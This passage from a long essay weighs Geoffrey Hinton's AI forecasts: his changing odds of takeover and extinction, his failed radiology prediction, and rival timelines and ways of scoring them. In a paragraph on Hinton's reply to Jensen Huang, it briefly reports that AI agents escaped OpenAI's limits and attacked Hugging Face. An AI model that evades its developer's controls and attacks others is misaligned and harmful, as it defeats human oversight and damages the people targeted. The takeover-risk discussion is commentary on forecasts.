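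Eighteen months later, in the second CBS interview, he put the chance of a takeover at 10 to 20%. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reported the figure as the risk that AI will "eventually" take control. Neither this estimate nor the earlier one had a time limit, so a difference in time limits can't explain the drop. Read literally, the drop is the largest change in any of his danger estimates, and it means he became less pessimistic. He gave a similar figure to CNN in December 2025, according to Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns*.

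In December 2024 he had given BBC Radio 4 the same figure, 10 to 20%, as the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Leaving aside deliberate misuse by people, a takeover at any time should be more likely than extinction by 2054, because AI could take control without killing everyone, or could take control after 2054. If both figures are exact, nearly every takeover would have to kill everyone by 2054.

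Hinton probably didn't mean these estimates to be exact. He called the takeover figure a "wild guess" on CBS, and said experts could agree only that the probability was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. keenon, in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, described the 10 to 20% estimate as his way of saying he has no more idea than anyone else.

By 18 October 2026 he had given BBC Newsnight what looks like a familiar number over a much shorter period. Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*, reported that he did not consider a 10% risk of extinction within ten years an unreasonable estimate. With the same flat yearly chance as before, the figures that have deadlines compare as follows:

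| Statement | Yearly chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 10–20% within 30 years (December 2024) | 0.35–0.74% | 3.5–7.2% |
| Catastrophic harm, 20% within 20 years (July 2025) | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Extinction, 10% within ten years (October 2026) | 1.0% | 10% |

The Newsnight figure is therefore 1.4 to three times as high as the December 2024 figure, even though both include the number 10. If Hinton adopted it as his own, he did raise his estimate. It is close to the July 2025 figure in Digital Watch's summary, but catastrophic harm is broader than extinction. Even this higher risk comes to only about 3% over three years, far less than the Danish headline suggests.

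But "not unreasonable" is weaker than "my estimate", and within days a much lower number appeared. Alpañés (2026) covered Hinton's visit to the Starmus Festival in Tenerife for El País in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*. The headline quotes Hinton as giving "a 1% chance it will destroy us".

"Destroy us" sounds like extinction, the same event he had discussed on Newsnight. The headline gives no time period, so the two figures may not cover the same ten years. If they do, his own estimate was a tenth of the figure he had just declined to call unreasonable. He could hold both views, since people often consider a colleague's higher estimate defensible. If the 1% has no time limit, it conflicts much more sharply with the 10 to 20% he gave for extinction within 30 years.

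The 1% is weak evidence that Hinton had become less worried. That same month, as Constantin reported, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. He may have started to separate extinction from takeover. A 1% chance of extinction is consistent with a 10 to 20% chance of takeover if 5 to 10% of takeovers would kill everyone. That would be a new position for Hinton, who in December 2024 had put the chance of extinction itself at 10 to 20%.

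## Who disagrees, and how the forecast stands in December 2026

Hinton's critics also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang think he expects too much too soon. In 2023, several forecasters already thought 20 years was far too long. The writer Alberto Romero thought people were missing how little Hinton claimed to know. Nobody can show that the forecast was wrong before March 2043, but people already disagree about whether it has come true.

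### The limits of language models

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine. Nicholas Thompson put LeCun's case to Hinton in the July 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed. As Thompson described it, LeCun's argument is that the models learn mostly from text, can't plan, and have no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things work that would let them predict the results of an action.

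LeCun added a mathematical argument in a talk in March 2023. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, and the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error in each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. Long pieces of reasoning should therefore almost always fail.

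The weak point is the assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake. Newer models write out their reasoning, backtrack after detecting a mistake, and can run programs to check their work. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Such a result would be very unlikely if errors piled up uncorrected.

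Hinton told Thompson that AI was improving on all of LeCun's fronts. Thompson then raised a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models broke down when puzzles got hard enough. Hinton replied that a person who gives up on very hard problems can still reason, just not very well. This is a good reply to the claim that the models can't reason at all, but it doesn't show that they will solve the hard problems. When Thompson pressed him on that, Hinton said it depends how smart they get.

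LeCun hasn't softened his criticism of language models. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and in January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end for superintelligence. But in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, which is well within Hinton's 20 years. He disagrees mostly about the method, and Hinton's forecast would still be right if LeCun's method produced general-purpose AI first.

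Marcus objected more directly to the idea that AI was close to overtaking people. In October 2023 he added his own replies to the transcript of a Hinton interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, and Stephen Downes responded to those replies in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* As examples of basic failures, Marcus cited a chatbot that had invented a vote making Liz Cheney Speaker of the House, and models that could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not identify her son. Hinton had said that predicting the next word really well requires understanding. Marcus answered that, with enough text, a system can predict reasonably well without understanding.

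Downes replied that people make mistakes too, and that the models don't work by looking up similar sentences. He was right about how they work, but his first reply is inadequate, because an employee who occasionally makes things up with complete confidence is hard to rely on, however clever they are the rest of the time. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better than his individual examples, which have aged badly because developers can fix them.

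Hinton also said in that interview that in five years, which would be October 2028, AI "may well be able to reason better than us". Marcus responded by citing what Hinton had said in 2016 about radiologists.

### Huang and the radiologists

Huang made the same objection on Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said, as Constantin reported. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called the 10% risk of catastrophe "not grounded on science". Huang argued that such talk is itself harmful because it scares young people away from college. He has an obvious interest, since he runs the company that sells most of the chips AI runs on, but radiology is a fair test of Hinton's predictions.

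According to TechNews, Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton's original claim, made at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, was narrower. He said people should stop training radiologists, and The New Republic quotes him as calling it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might be ten years.

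The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time and recalls that nobody on stage pushed back. He distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis and his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the first, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and what radiologists do all day.

The prediction came partly true on tests and much less so in hospitals. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia, and hundreds of later products that did well on benchmarks. Most of these products look for one finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Doctors may also rely on the software too much. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening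 specialists using computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%.

The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in a decade, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Decoder reported that the Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists to over 400 while adopting more than 250 AI models. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025.

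Some commentary cites evidence that doesn't directly test Hinton's claim about radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's claim was about the doctors who read the images.

Huang's explanation is the best part of his case. As Fortune (2026) reported, he says that a job has a purpose and that the purpose involves many tasks, so automating some of the tasks leaves the purpose in place. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Suppose AI halves that part, and the rest of the work grows in line with the number of scans. Each scan then takes 82% as much of a radiologist's time as before:

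1 − 0.36 ÷ 2 = 0.82

1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22

A 22% rise in scans would be enough to keep every radiologist as busy as before, and caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The 36% share may be too low for a typical radiologist, since one reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the total includes meals, teaching and hands-on procedures. If the share is higher, AI would free up more time, and scans would have to rise further to fill it.

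Law and insurance also slow the adoption of AI in radiology. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

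In May 2025, Hinton said that his prediction about radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. Two months later, he partly blamed the medical profession's conservatism for his error.

By June 2026 Hinton was blaming himself for his forecast about radiologists. In a podcast transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and said he had been "way early". He said he had not realised that cheaper scans would lead to more scans, and that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He remembered the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital",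 but Gans saw him make it on a conference stage, and there is a video.

Hinton missed the five-year date in his radiology forecast, and the ten years he allowed as a fallback ran out in 2026. The error is relevant to general-purpose AI because both times he reasoned from rapid progress on some tasks to a date for something much broader. Stretching his 2023 forecast by his own factor of three would move 2043 to 2083, but one radiology forecast is weak evidence for so large a change, and his 2015 remark about "no sooner than 2070" now looks like a mistake in the opposite direction.

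### Hinton's reply

Hinton answered Huang in *The Guardian* in October 2026. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In a fuller version of his answer, in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he added that the purpose of giving a number is to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody knows how serious it is. He had told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess".

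This is a reasonable answer about the 10%, because people take precautions against risks they can't measure, and Huang had no better estimate to offer. It would be stronger if Hinton had explained why the number is 10% rather than 0.1%, since most people would board a bus if the risk were low enough.

That reply doesn't answer criticism of his dates. "Within five years" was a specific prediction, and so, read naturally, was "20 years or less". Hinton gave part of a better reply in the same interview. He said that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". *The Guardian* reported the remark alongside an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. One warning that came true is enough to show that not all his predictions were wrong.

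### Was 20 years too slow?

Some forecasters in 2023 gave much shorter timelines than Hinton. That August, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that AI might be two or three years from seeming like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In a LessWrong discussion that November, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a median of four years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra gave 13 years and Ege Erdil 40. Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting human-level AI by 2029.

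Their best argument was that Hinton had noticed the trend but not extrapolated it. If a few years of larger models and more computing power had taken AI from broken sentences to explaining jokes, a few more might bring much of the remaining progress needed for general-purpose AI, especially once AI helped with the research.

Amodei's conversational test now looks easy, but he has become less sure how AI that passes it will affect jobs. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Fortune reported in July 2026 that he had retreated from that claim and now said automation may expand what people are responsible for. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that his estimate had moved to around 2030. Kurzweil has kept his date, and Hinton said in July 2025 that he was worried Kurzweil might be right.

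Most researchers in 2022 expected a longer wait than Hinton did. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences for the research group AI Impacts, and got 738 responses. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when they asked 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in autumn 2023, the date moved up to 2047.

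Hinton's 2043 was therefore 17 years earlier than the date from the last survey before he spoke, and four years earlier than the date from the next one. The true gap is wider, because 2043 was the end of his range and the survey dates are midpoints. But the researchers were forecasting machines that beat people at every task, including physical work, which is harder than general-purpose AI in most senses of the term. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 group about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the date moved to 2116.

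Hinton's forecast was bold among academics but fairly conservative on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and build up a track record. In March 2023 the median forecast there for a "weakly general" AI was around 2026 or 2027. To qualify, a system had to pass a short Turing test, do well on a maths exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. For a stricter version, which also had to assemble a model car, the median was roughly the early 2030s.

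### Does low confidence make the number useless?

Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, argued that readers had noticed how afraid Hinton was, and how many experts agreed, but not how confident he was that his fears would come true. Romero thought that Hinton was worried because he didn't know what would happen, and that journalists had changed the story by presenting his remarks as knowledge.

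Hinton's own words support this. He qualified his published range with "without much confidence" that same week, and he later gave even odds on AI smarter than people within 20 years, a forecast that can't be badly wrong whatever happens.

Romero's objection gives more reason to doubt Hinton's date than to dismiss his revision of it. The move from "20 to 50 years" to "20 years or less" is informative even if both ranges are vague. A government listening to Hinton could have left the problem to its successors before 2023, but it couldn't safely do so afterwards, even without a precise date.

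### Has it already happened?

AI has improved quickly since then. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

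In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, the public had underestimated it even more, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. This is good evidence against the view that Hinton's timeline was too short, though Todd scored forecasts of things like benchmarks and revenue, and general-purpose AI may need abilities that those don't measure.

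Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI, at least his third such announcement, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. If he is right, Hinton's forecast came true more than 16 years before its deadline. Yet later that month Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

Huang's standard for AGI is loose. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", and the test they were discussing was whether AI could create a billion-dollar company. In the passage Lockwood quotes, Huang thought this possible because "you didn't say forever", so an app that took off briefly would count. He was claiming only that AI could do this, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that it stays hypothetical until somebody builds such a business. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that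 'god AI' is a myth* reports that he considers an all-powerful "god AI" very far away.

Marcus questioned Huang's financial motive. The economist Basil Halperin, using a stricter definition of AGI as AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", said that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he supervised it for three hours. Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table.

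Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the strict definition into ten tasks, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, so the list is harder to meet than the definition it is supposed to capture.

Halperin prefers to watch interest rates. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, real interest rates should rise by about as much. They have risen three to four points since 2021, but he attributes only part of that to AI companies' spending. Investors are probably better at judging growth than intelligence, and an AI could match a well-educated adult for years before it changed the growth rate.

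### How to score it

A Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast and squares the result, so lower is better. Someone who gave general-purpose AI a 70% chance by March 2043 would score

(1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it arrives in time

(0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't

If a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when f equals p, so the rule rewards forecasters for announcing the chance they believe.

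Hinton gave no percentage on CBS, so nobody can score his forecast, but readers could still compare some possible versions of it with the researchers' surveys. The survey rows below assume the same chance of arrival every year and treat the researchers' harder target as if it were Hinton's.

| Forecast for March 2043 | Probability | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative confident forecast | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
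| Even odds | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2023 researcher survey | about 44% | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2022 researcher survey | about 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Even odds earn 0.25 either way, which is Romero's objection in numbers. The bigger problem is deciding what counts as an arrival.

| Test | Position in December 2026 | "20 years or less" |
|---|---|---|
| AI with several uses, such as translation and answering questions (Fox News, 2023) | Met before Hinton spoke | Trivially right |
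| AI that could create a billion-dollar company (Huang) | Met, according to Huang; no such company yet | Right, if Huang is the judge |
| AI that can do most intellectual work | Not met, if 41.3% of freelance projects is a fair guide | Open |
| AI that matches a well-educated adult (Halperin) | Not met | Open |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply (AI Impacts) | Not met | Open |

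The illustrative 70% forecast would already have scored 0.09 under Huang's test. Under one of the stricter tests, the same forecast could still score 0.49, more than five times worse.

The third test is the closest to what Hinton probably meant, and it may be the next that AI passes. A score above 50% on the Remote Labor Index would be a reasonable point to start arguing that it has. That wouldn't settle the matter, because freelancers mostly do self-contained projects with a clear brief, while much of the intellectual work in a company is working out what the brief should be.
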